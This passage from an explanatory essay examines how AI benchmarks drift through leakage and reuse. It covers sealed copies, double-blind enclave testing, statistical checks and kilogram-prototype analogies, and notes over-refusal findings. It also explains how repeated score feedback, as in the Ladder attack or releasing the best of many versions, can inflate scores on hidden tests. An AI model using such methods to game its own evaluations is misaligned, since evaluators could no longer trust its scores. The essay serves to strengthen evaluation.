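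MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four versions of the test. Developers can run a demo of 1,200 prompts, or the full practice set, on their own machines with an open-source judge. They can then run practice prompts online with MLCommons' private judge. Only the official test combines that judge with the confidential prompts, and only its results may appear under the MLCommons name. Developers can do their tuning on the practice prompts, so the confidential ones are used much less often.

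MLCommons also has a reserve set of prompts that no model had processed before a pilot in 2026. The reserve closely resembles the unopened tier but has a different purpose. Under "continuous prompt stewardship" (MLCommons, 2026), the consortium plans to replace prompts when, for example, they no longer distinguish between models. This keeps the test useful for new models but means it is no longer frozen. Someone with a frozen benchmark would leave the old items in place and use the reserve to check them. The plan also includes a record of who wrote each prompt, when, how and why, which would be very valuable to anyone attempting a later rewrite.

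The ARC Prize Foundation sorts its hidden puzzles by who can see them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the second version has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation has sent to commercial models, and 120 fully private ones for final competition scoring. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that the third version has 55 semi-private games, which mostly go to big AI companies. The foundation bars the companies from retaining the tasks, turns off web search during tests, and limits how many models it tests, partly to reduce exposure. It still acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version roughly every year.

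Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private set. Scale Labs, part of one of the two organisations behind the exam, describes the private set as a periodic check for models overfitting to the public questions.

### The developer's servers

Many leading models are closed, meaning that only the developer has the weights. To test one, an outsider normally sends the items to the developer's servers, which receive them in plain text and can log every one. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, where students forget most of what they read.

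Contracts reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that items can accidentally end up in later training data even when a company has promised not to log them. In safety tests, thousands of harmful prompts would also set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges authorised channels with providers in advance. Presumably this also makes it easy for the provider to identify the prompts as a test.

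None of this applies to open-weight models, because the keeper can download them and run a sealed set on them any number of times without disclosing it. To allow the same for a closed model, the developer would have to give the evaluator the weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

They propose a secure enclave instead. This is a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company hosting it should be unable to read the contents. A test runs as follows:

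1. The evaluator and the developer each obtain a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave and check it against the software they expect.
2. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out sections, provided those sections use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

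In a 2026 pilot, the nonprofit auditor AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way with prompts from AILuminate's reserve set. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

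In the pilot described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), keeping the test prompts hidden from Google depended partly on trusting Google, the company under test. According to the technical paper, some of Google's code remained proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. The enclave also ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the software fingerprint. These are reasons to soften Isaac, Messing and Lum's statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

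Even so, the pilot is a big improvement on sending prompts to an ordinary server. Trask and colleagues say that the method added less than 5% to the computing required, and that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. But the pilot needed only one graphics processor, and the largest models would need many linked together. If the method scales, a keeper could use a sealed set repeatedly without revealing its contents. The set could still wear, because developers can tune a model to the scores they receive.

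### Can outsiders trust items they cannot see?

A hidden benchmark could be badly made or biased, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. Truong and colleagues point to organisations that write a private benchmark and also sell access or consulting, which gives them a reason to favour their clients. They also note that a test advertised as measuring general intelligence might mostly measure coding.

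Their answer is to keep the items private and publish the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The College Board does this with the SAT, keeping live questions secret but publishing specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. MLCommons makes the same argument for AILuminate. This answers the worry about coding well, but a well-designed test can still have faulty items or wrong marks, and someone independent has to check for those. The ARC Prize Foundation has an outside academic panel that reviews its methods and security but not every result.

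Random division also lets outsiders estimate how many hidden items are faulty, because it makes the public set a fair sample of the hidden ones. If they examine the 2,000 public items and find 60 faulty, or 3%, they can expect a hidden set of 1,000 to contain about 30 faulty items, and can be fairly confident that the number is between 17 and 43. They could not rely on this estimate if the hidden set had been written separately.

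This works only if the keeper divided the items at random and has not altered them since. To make alterations detectable, the keeper could publish a checksum of each sealed set on the first day and release the items when the set is retired. Anyone could then confirm that the items were the originals and mark the stored answers again. Until the release, outsiders would have to rely on the keeper's word, or on an auditor who had seen the items.

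## Comparing the benchmark with its copies

Once a keeper has a sealed copy, the test for drift starts with a subtraction. For each model, the gap is

G = score on the public set − score on the sealed copy

A model that has learned leaked public items should have a positive gap, but so should every model if the public items happen to be easier. To separate the two, the keeper runs a check model whose training ended before the benchmark's publication. It cannot have learned the items, so apart from chance its gap comes only from the difference in difficulty. Subtracting it gives a corrected gap:

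D = G(new model) − G(check model)

Suppose the check model refuses 80.0% of the public requests and 78.5% of the sealed ones, while a newer model refuses 84.0% and 78.5%. Then D is 5.5 − 1.5, or 4.0 points. Economists call this calculation "difference in differences". Applying it to a frozen safety benchmark is an inference, although the studies below all use parts of it.

The check model's gap serves the same purpose as the 1889 certificates, which recorded how far each copy's mass was from the IPK's at the start. Nobody can now weigh the IPK as it was in 1889, but a benchmark's keeper who forgot to measure the starting difference can still do so by running the check model on both tests, provided someone saved its weights. The model will answer as it would have before publication.

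The calculation depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|
| The check model never saw the items | The writers took some items from older web pages | Too low |
| The sealed copy has not leaked | Earlier tests sent it to the developer's servers | Too low |
| The difference in difficulty is equal for both models | Harder items cost a weak model more than a strong one | Too high or too low |
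| Both sets get the same prompts and scorer | Someone marks the sealed answers with a newer judge | Too high or too low |
| Only leakage favours the public set | Developers tuned the model to its public scores | Positive without a leak |

The last row means that D measures leakage and wear together. If a lenient judge grades both sets, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one. The judge in the first example marks 95% of refusals but also 30% of compliant answers, so a true gap of 4.0 points would be measured as 2.6.

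### How many items it takes

With 1,000 items in each set and a model that gets 80% right, the standard error of G is 1.8 percentage points, and a keeper might treat a gap above 3.5 points as drift, as in the four-tier scheme. But if the true shift were 3.5 points, half of all comparisons would miss it. The keeper can detect a shift in 80% of comparisons only if it is at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 5 points. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% threshold and 0.84 for the 80% power. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many items, and detecting a 1-point shift takes about 25,000 items per set.

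Subtracting a check model's gap adds the noise in that gap. If the two models failed on unrelated items, the standard error of D would be 2.5 points. But models tend to fail on the same hard items. If one set happens to contain more of these, both models do worse on it, and the subtraction removes much of the effect. The standard error is

SE(D) = √(0.32 × (1 − ρ) × (1 + 1/*k*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of items per set, ρ is the correlation between two models' marks on the same items, and *k* is the number of check models averaged. The formula assumes that every model gets 80% right and that every pair has the same ρ. For 1,000 items per set, it gives:

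| Calculation | Standard error | Shift found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| G alone | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| D, one check model, ρ = 0 | 2.5 points | 7.1 points |
| D, one check model, ρ = 0.5 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| D, one check model, ρ = 0.8 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| D, ten check models, ρ = 0.5 | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |

With a single check model, D is less noisy than G only if ρ is above 0.5. If the sealed copy was written separately, the keeper needs the subtraction even when it adds noise, because a larger sample doesn't remove a real difference in difficulty between the benchmark and the copy.

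Running the same items again reduces the noise on each item but does not add independent items. For this reason, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) counts items rather than answers when testing for significance.

The BIPM's balances were far more precise. By the third verification, the divergence between the IPK and its copies was about 50 times the standard deviation of a single comparison. To see a drift of 4 points that clearly, a benchmark's keeper would need a standard error of 0.08 points, which requires 500,000 items per set. Most benchmark makers do not estimate their noise. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

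### A copy that was harder than the original

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two collections of photographs on which researchers had tuned classifiers for almost a decade. They would have preferred to use a random half of the original collection that had been kept hidden, but they knew of none. So they collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 from the same sources, repeating the original selection process. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

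They considered three causes: tuning to the old images, a difference between the two sets, and chance. With 10,000 images, the margin of error is about 1 point, which rules out chance. They compared classifiers of different ages to separate the other two causes. Later classifiers followed more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost the most accuracy if tuning were the cause.

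| Classifier | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| An older method on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |

In percentage points, the older classifiers lost more accuracy. Using them as check models gives a D of −9.6 points on CIFAR-10 and −1.8 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that tuning was an unlikely explanation for the losses and that the new images were slightly harder. The ranking of the classifiers also hardly changed.

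I read the first of those figures as a warning about the method. A keeper who used the older CIFAR-10 method as the check model could have missed a leak that raised the best classifier's score by nine points. The result also depends on the scale. The best classifier's error rate nearly tripled while the older method's nearly doubled, so the newer classifier got worse by more on that measure.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a similar dependence on scale when comparing six models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor. A slope of 1 would mean that every model shifted by the same amount. The slope was 1.312 in percentages but 0.976 in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take 23 to 31 models with scores on both tests. Random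 division avoids the problem altogether. A keeper can also avoid most of it by choosing check models about as strong as the new one, but models trained before publication soon fall behind newer ones.

The new images were harder even though Recht and colleagues (2019) had carefully tried to match them to the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to the matching. About ten people had judged whether each candidate image showed the object on its label. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency, and Recht and colleagues picked new images with the same selection frequencies as the old ones.

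Ten people give only a rough reading, and the candidates came from a pool with many poor images, so some poor images got high readings by luck and entered the new test set. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged ones that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in 1,000 will show ten heads, and you would need more flips to tell it from a rigged coin.

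They repeated the measurement by showing each image to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the earlier readings had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. About 70% of the apparent drop had come from the way the copy was made.

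The same thing could happen to a keeper who writes new harmful requests and keeps those that a reference model refuses in, say, eight runs out of ten. Adding requests would not remove the bias. Running each request more times would reduce it, as would a fresh set of runs after the selection. Subtracting a check model's gap would also remove much of it, since the harder copy would lower the check model's score too.

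### Fresh problems in mathematics and software

For language models, the classic study is from 2024. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new word problems to match GSM8k, a widely used public set. They called the new set GSM1k and checked its difficulty in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one, and asked them to find the new one. People succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
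- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. These people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- They ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, and found little difference between the sets.

The third check is the check-model method, but both models were weak at arithmetic, so their scores might not have shown a difference in difficulty. The second check is also imprecise. With 14 people, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 problems if the two sets of results are independent.

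Some models scored as much as 8 points lower on the new problems. At about 1,200 items per set and 80% correct, that is nearly five standard errors. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed almost no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company was unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. A gap near zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked, but fairly good evidence that any leak had little effect on the score.

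Annual competitions supply new problems without anyone having to commission them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year. It used human contestants in place of check models, on the assumption that if the top 10% of contestants scored higher in 2024, a model should too. Many models exceeded their expected 2024 score by 10 to 20 points, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition.

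With only 30 problems in each set, the standard error of the gap between two sets can be as high as 10 points for a model that gets 80% right, however many times it attempts each problem. An excess of 10 points in one model could easily be chance. Many models shared the excess, but they had all taken the same 60 problems, so their 2024 scores would all have risen together if that year's problems happened to suit AI models. The 40-point outlier and the contrast with HMMT are better evidence of leakage.

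Balunovic and colleagues found that similar versions of eight of the new 2025 AIME problems were already online. They judged that these were mostly easier problems and did not affect the overall results.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret without a control for difficulty. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared scores on competition problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on the older problems. All the models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but in some other competitions the effect was mixed or reversed, probably because difficulty varied from year to year.

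SWE-bench Verified, the main public test of software repair, has 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and stored tests check whether it works. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed, for each model, the bugs whose fixes had probably been in its training data, then recalculated its score. On bugs that take a person one to four hours, the ten best submissions each lost more than 20% of their original score. On quicker bugs they lost less than 10%. The overall loss shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025, which fits the finding that stronger models depend less on leaked answers.

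These figures compare two parts of one benchmark that were not split at random. Wu and colleagues classed a fix as leaked if it was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff date. Fixes that programmers later rewrote or removed may have been for harder bugs. A check model trained before any of the fixes existed could show how much of the loss comes from this difference in difficulty.

Comparing a benchmark with its replacement is riskier still. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had also audited the 27.6% of Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench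 Pro were broken too. If broken tasks always reject correct answers, a perfect model with no leaked data would score about 84% on Verified and 70% on Pro, a gap of 14 points.

In another example, from *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed only 20.23% of the bugs in an evaluation based on a new collection of 10,169 Python tasks, a far smaller share than on SWE-bench. Leakage might explain part of the gap, but the two sets of tasks were not matched for difficulty, so we can't conclude that the benchmark has drifted.

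Some newer tests have private items from the start. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks written by experts, 76 of them private. This protects most of the test, but 24 public tasks are too few for a useful comparison. For a model that solves 80% of the tasks, the gap between its public and private scores would have to be about 26 points for a keeper to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### When the score is a refusal rate

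No published study appears to have made this comparison for refusal rates, with a public set, a matched sealed set and check models from before publication. AILuminate has most of what such a study would need. MLCommons describes its online practice prompts as a random subset of about half the full set, so a model that has seen neither half should refuse at nearly the same rate on both. With 12,000 prompts per set and an 80% refusal rate, a keeper could detect a shift of about 1.4 percentage points. The public grades have only five levels, from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*), so the comparison would need the underlying percentages.

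MLCommons reports that BenchRisk, an independent framework for rating benchmarks, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 across 26 benchmarks. This rating reflects how well a benchmark guards against known ways of failing, and does not measure the gap between the benchmark and its copies.

Refusal tests are harder to check than arithmetic tests because many models refuse nearly everything. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models typically accepted fewer than 10% of plainly toxic prompts. A model that already refuses 98% of requests can gain at most 2 points from a leak, even if every item leaked. The table shows how many items a keeper would need to detect the leak of a fifth of the public set, with 80% power and using G alone:

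| Refusal rate before the leak | Rise in the public score | Items needed per set |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 points | 1,600 |
| 90% | 2.0 points | 3,500 |
| 95% | 1.0 point | 7,400 |
| 98% | 0.4 points | 19,000 |

A benchmark of harder requests, which models refuse less often, would therefore be easier to monitor. The keeper has to choose those requests before freezing the test.

Harmful requests also differ from arithmetic problems because the desired response to all of them is to refuse. Learning the answer to one arithmetic problem rarely gives away the next, but a model that learns to refuse leaked requests about poison will probably refuse more of the sealed ones too. The gap is then smaller than the effect of the leak. Developers can produce the same result by training on look-alike requests.

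A higher refusal rate can also come from indiscriminate caution. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

A keeper could therefore write a harmless twin for each request in both sets, with similar wording but an innocent purpose, and calculate the same gap for the twins. Suppose a newer model refuses more harmful requests in the public set than in the sealed one. If it also refuses more of the public set's harmless twins, it has probably learned to react to the wording. If the gap appears only for harmful requests, the model may have learned those particular items. This step is an inference, and it doubles the number of requests to write.

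### Looking for the leak itself

An investigator can search the training data for the items instead of measuring the effect on scores. This gives direct evidence of leakage and shows which items leaked. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) found that 53 of 135 AIME problems overlapped with one training set, DAPO. Removing them left only two problems from 2022 and four from 2023, too few to represent those years well. Wu and colleagues found about 70% of the fixes from six software benchmarks in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code.

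For most leading models, only the developer can search the training data for benchmark items. Searches for matching text also miss translations and rewordings, and finding an item does not show that it changed the score. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Llemma models. Their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data, but the models had almost no gap between their scores on GSM8k and on its copy.

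Outsiders can instead test whether a model has memorised the items, for example by measuring the probability it assigns to their exact text. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between this measure and the gap between scores on the benchmark and its copy. One of the models with the largest gaps, a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, assigned relatively low probability to the GSM8k text. It may have learned the reasoning through a second model that graded its steps during training. In Wu and colleagues' tests, four probability-based methods performed close to chance at identifying leaked fixes. Closed models often do not provide these probabilities.

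Wu and colleagues' own method needs only a model's written answers and a project's public history. They look for pieces of code that recur within the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context. They give the model the beginning of each piece and count how often it produces the right ending. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed 10% of the time, it would get six of 20 attempts right only about 1% of the time. If the results indicate that the model trained on the project, they check whether the fix was in the code at the training cutoff. On models with known training data, the method ranked a leaked item above a clean one about 90% of the time.

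There are also more direct signs. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that leading models can name the faulty file from a bug report alone. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites reports of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reproducing material from SWE-bench Verified word for word. But a model can benefit from having seen an item even if it can't recite it. Refusal tests are harder still to check this way, because a model asked to complete a half-finished harmful request may refuse whether or not it remembers the rest.

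The approaches work best together. In the earlier example of 200 leaked requests out of 1,000, the score on the whole public set rises by 4 points, which is 2.2 standard errors of G. If the keeper knows which 200 leaked and compares them with the other 800, the difference is 20 points, or about six standard errors. The leaked requests might already have been easier, so the keeper should also run the check model on both groups and subtract the difference between its two scores.

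## Telling a passing shift from a lasting one

Once a keeper has found a gap between a benchmark and its copy, the next thing to settle is whether it will last. Waiting to see if it closes is the obvious approach, but the record of the two oldest American prototypes shows why it can mislead. K20 is the national standard and K4 is the cylinder that American staff use to check it. Kubarych and Abbott list the BIPM's values for both, given here up to 1999 in micrograms relative to one kilogram:

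| | 1889 | 1937 | 1948 | 1984 | 1992 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20 | −39 | −21 | −19 | −22 | −21 | −39 |
| K4 | −75 | – | – | −106 | – | −116 |

K20 seems to have gained some mass and then recovered, while K4 kept losing mass. K4's loss is real, totaling 41 µg over the whole period, about eight times the combined uncertainty of the first and last values. But most of it happened before 1984, and the last 10 µg is hardly larger than its uncertainty of about 9 µg.

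K20's recovery is more doubtful. It lost 18 µg between 1992 and 1999, about four times the uncertainty, so the loss was real. One lasting change may have offset an earlier one. Jabbour and Davis (2001), in *Effects of Cleaning on the US Prototype Kilograms*, call its behaviour "peculiar" and note that the losses of the two cylinders since 1984 are more consistent with each other.

Jabbour and Davis write that both cylinders had been kept and used under similar conditions, so heavier use probably doesn't explain K4's larger loss. The evidence for damage is stronger. Davis (1985), in *Recalibration of the U.S. National Prototype Kilogram*, quotes a 1947 laboratory notebook that records numerous scratches on K4's top and bottom. Nobody had written down how they got there. K20's surface had stayed nearly as its makers described it.

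### Washing as a test

A wash is more informative than waiting because it removes one suspected cause and leaves the rest. When K4 reached the BIPM for its 1984 calibration, it measured −75 µg, exactly its value in 1889. Without a wash, staff would have concluded that its mass had been stable for 95 years. Washing lowered it to −106 µg, so 31 µg of dirt had offset an equal loss of metal. Similarly, K20 arrived in 1999 at −19 µg, its 1948 value, and a wash removed 20 µg.

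In 2014 the wash took 16.8 µg off the IPK, and an average of 15 µg off the IPK and its six official copies. Staff washed two of the copies a third time to find out whether they had finished:

| Official copy | First wash | Second wash | Third wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 7 | −8.7 µg | −6.6 µg | +0.4 µg |
| No. 32 | −9.7 µg | −3.0 µg | +0.1 µg |

The third wash changed the mass by no more than the scatter of the weighings, so the method had removed all it could. Contaminants that survive washing, such as mercury, could still have remained.

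Dirt comes back quickly at first after cleaning. The IPK gained about 0.02 µg a day in the first 70 days, a rate of about 7 µg a year, whereas the 16.8 µg that staff had just washed off had taken 22 years to build up. Stock reports that the gain slows after about 100 days. A long-term rate estimated from the first 70 days would therefore be nearly ten times too high.

Cleaning can also cause problems. In 1947 American staff cleaned K20 using their own method and made it about 20 µg heavier. In 1971 they suspected that a wash had not cleaned K4 properly, cleaned it again more vigorously, and then noticed new damage on its surface. By 1984, measurements of the difference between the two cylinders had ranged from 11 to 84 µg. Davis concluded that laboratories had to follow the BIPM's method strictly to get stable results.

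Davis also tried a test that needs no extra washing. If prototypes drift steadily, two calibrations of the same prototype should disagree more the further apart in time they are. Davis pooled 18 mass differences from 13 prototypes, leaving out known accidents and the years of poor cleaning between 1891 and 1945. The differences had a standard deviation of 10 µg and looked no larger over 95 years than over ten. The data were limited, but they suggest that much of the scatter came from cleaning and weighing. A benchmark's keeper could likewise compare re-runs of a check model a week apart with re-runs two years apart.

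### Separating wear from time

A wash removes dirt but cannot replace metal. To estimate how much metal weighing had removed, the BIPM fitted an equation to its records. de Mirandés (2016), in *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016*, gives it for each cylinder as

m(t) = m₀ + γ·(time since last cleaning) + Σ ω·N

m₀ is the starting mass and γ is the change per year since the last wash. N is the number of weighings on a given balance and ω is the change per weighing on that balance, which is negative if the balance causes wear. The sum runs over all the balances because some cause more wear than others.

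The equation is useful only if some cylinders are weighed more often than others. If every cylinder were weighed 100 times a year, each would have a mass of m₀ + (γ + 100ω)·t, and the records would give only the sum γ + 100ω. A yearly gain of 1 µg from dirt and a loss of 0.01 µg per weighing would look the same as no change.

Suppose one cylinder is weighed 120 times a year and another 20 times. If the first loses 3 µg a year relative to the second, ω is −3/100, or −0.03 µg per weighing. This assumes that both wear by the same amount per weighing and collect the same amount of dirt. Because the dirt cancels out of the comparison, finding γ still requires washing.

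The BIPM provides such contrasts by using some of its mass standards more often than others. According to *Report from the BIPM mass laboratories* (Stock, 2017), in 2016 staff weighed two of the six current-use standards 120 times each, two 60 times each and two 20 times each. The results for 2015 and 2016 agreed with the equation's predictions to within 1 µg.

De Mirandés fitted the equation three times, with data starting in 1992, 2010 and 2014. The table shows what each fit gives for the change in mass between February 2014 and November 2016, in micrograms:

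| Standard | Weighings, 2014–16 | Data from 2014 | Data from 2010 | Data from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 42′ | 187 | −6.9 ± 1.4 | −10.8 ± 1.1 | −14.2 ± 2.1 |
| No. 63 | 320 | −3.8 ± 1.4 | −6.8 ± 1.3 | −9.2 ± 2.4 |
| No. 650 | 315 | +2.6 ± 0.7 | +0.8 ± 0.4 | +1.5 ± 0.8 |
| No. 9 | 40 | +1.4 ± 0.9 | −0.1 ± 0.9 | +0.6 ± 1.9 |
| No. 31 | 51 | +1.7 ± 1.3 | −1.6 ± 1.1 | −0.9 ± 2.2 |

No. 42′ lost mass in every fit, while the little-used Nos. 9 and 31 hardly changed. De Mirandés took this as support for keeping the tiers. But the estimated loss for No. 42′ doubles when the fit includes the older data, and that difference is much larger than the stated uncertainties. The number of weighings is also a poor guide to how much mass any single cylinder loses. No. 650 was weighed 315 times and lost nothing, and No. 42′ lost more than No. 63 despite far fewer weighings.

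The phrase "hardly moved" also needs careful reading. In the two shorter fits, de Mirandés set γ to zero for these five standards because nobody had washed them during the period. Those fits therefore left out the shared dirt that the 2019 wash later revealed.

The choice of equation had already caused disagreement. BIPM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015) records that staff compared four versions and preferred one with a wear term and no time term. Adding time improved the fit, but they thought it over-fitted the data, and a delegate remarked that time and wear were correlated. The BIPM put the uncertainty of its corrected masses at 3 µg. When a delegate asked for the uncertainty of the model itself, de Mirandés answered 17 µg.

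### Logged uses instead of weighings

A keeper could write a similar equation for the gap between the public and sealed scores. It is an inference from the BIPM's version:

gap(t) = g₀ + γ·(time since publication) + Σ ω·N

N is now the number of logged uses of the public set, with a separate ω for each kind of use. Sending items to a developer's servers discloses them. Reporting a score to a developer doesn't disclose any items, but it lets the developer tune to the score. Running an open-weight model on the keeper's own machine does neither, so its ω should be close to zero. The time term covers changes that occur without a logged use, such as when people copy the items onto web pages. Both γ and ω would normally be positive, since leakage and tuning raise the public score.

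As with the cylinders, the keeper has to use some items more than others. The keeper could, for example, divide 2,000 items at random into two halves and report scores on one half 40 times a year and on the other 4 times. If after two years a newer model scores 3.6 points higher on the half reported more often than on the other, the 72 extra reports have produced the difference, at 0.05 points each. The standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points, so this would be barely distinguishable from chance. Copying items onto the web affects both halves, so its effect cancels out, as the effect of dirt on the cylinders did.

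The log should also record who received each score. Weighing the cylinder wears it for everyone who relies on it, but a score report to one company mainly affects that company's models. A keeper can therefore compare companies that tested often with companies that rarely did. This comparison gives weaker evidence than the random halves do, because frequent testers may differ in other ways.

### Learning a test from its scores

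It may seem odd that a developer could wear out items without ever seeing them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how. Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject:

1. The entrant submits 100 sets of random answers and notes each score.
2. In every set that scored below 50%, the entrant reverses all the answers.
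3. For each question, the entrant then submits the answer that most of the sets give.

Each set is now slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the majority vote adds up the slight advantages. The final submission scores about 60%, although the entrant would get 50% on new questions. Simply keeping the best of 100 random sets would have given about 54%. The difference widens as the number of submissions grows:

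| Submissions | Best random set | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% |

When *k* submissions are fixed in advance and scored on *n* questions, the error from picking the best one grows roughly as √(log *k*/*n*). When earlier scores shape the next submission, which is called adaptive reuse, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*). For 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, the formulas give 0.07 and 0.32. The actual errors in the example are smaller, 0.04 and 0.10, because the formulas leave out constant factors.

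According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), a keeper who reports plain scores needs 100 times as many items to keep the same accuracy when going from 100 uses to 10,000. Adding random noise to every reported score reduces this to ten times. If developers chose all their submissions in advance, twice as many items would be enough. However, Dwork and colleagues prove in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that a test set can in theory be used to answer a number of adaptive questions almost exponential in its size.

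Their follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), offers a more practical method. The analyst works freely with one part of the data and can consult a held-out part only through an algorithm. If the two parts agree closely, the algorithm returns the answer from the open part. Otherwise, it returns the answer from the held-out part with noise added. A benchmark's keeper could similarly report the public score unless the sealed score differs noticeably, and in that case report the sealed score with noise added. The developer would learn very little about the sealed items from most tests. This protects against tuning to the scores, but not against a server that logs the items.

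Under the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, a leaderboard announces a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. The entrant then gets no feedback from small lucky gains.

In a refusal test, the developer knows that the desired response is to refuse, so there are no secret answers to work out. A more realistic worry is that the developer will select a version that scored well by chance. If a company trains 20 versions of a model that all refuse 80% of harmful requests, and releases the one with the best score on 1,000 items, that score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. If the versions mostly fail on the same items, with a correlation of 0.8, the score will be about 1.1 points too high.

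*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest and the final ranking uses another part. It found little sign of substantial overfitting, in line with what Recht and colleagues saw in image classifiers. This offers the keeper of a public safety benchmark only limited reassurance, because the benchmark publishes both the items and the desired response, while Kaggle's entrants did not have the test answers.

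On Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and argued that companies gain an unfair advantage by publishing only their best result. The site's operators disputed some of the paper's figures and replied that the advantage fades once a released model collects new votes. That is a good answer for a site that gets new questions every day, but on a frozen benchmark, whatever part of the advantage came from its particular items would remain.

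### How much a score varies anyway

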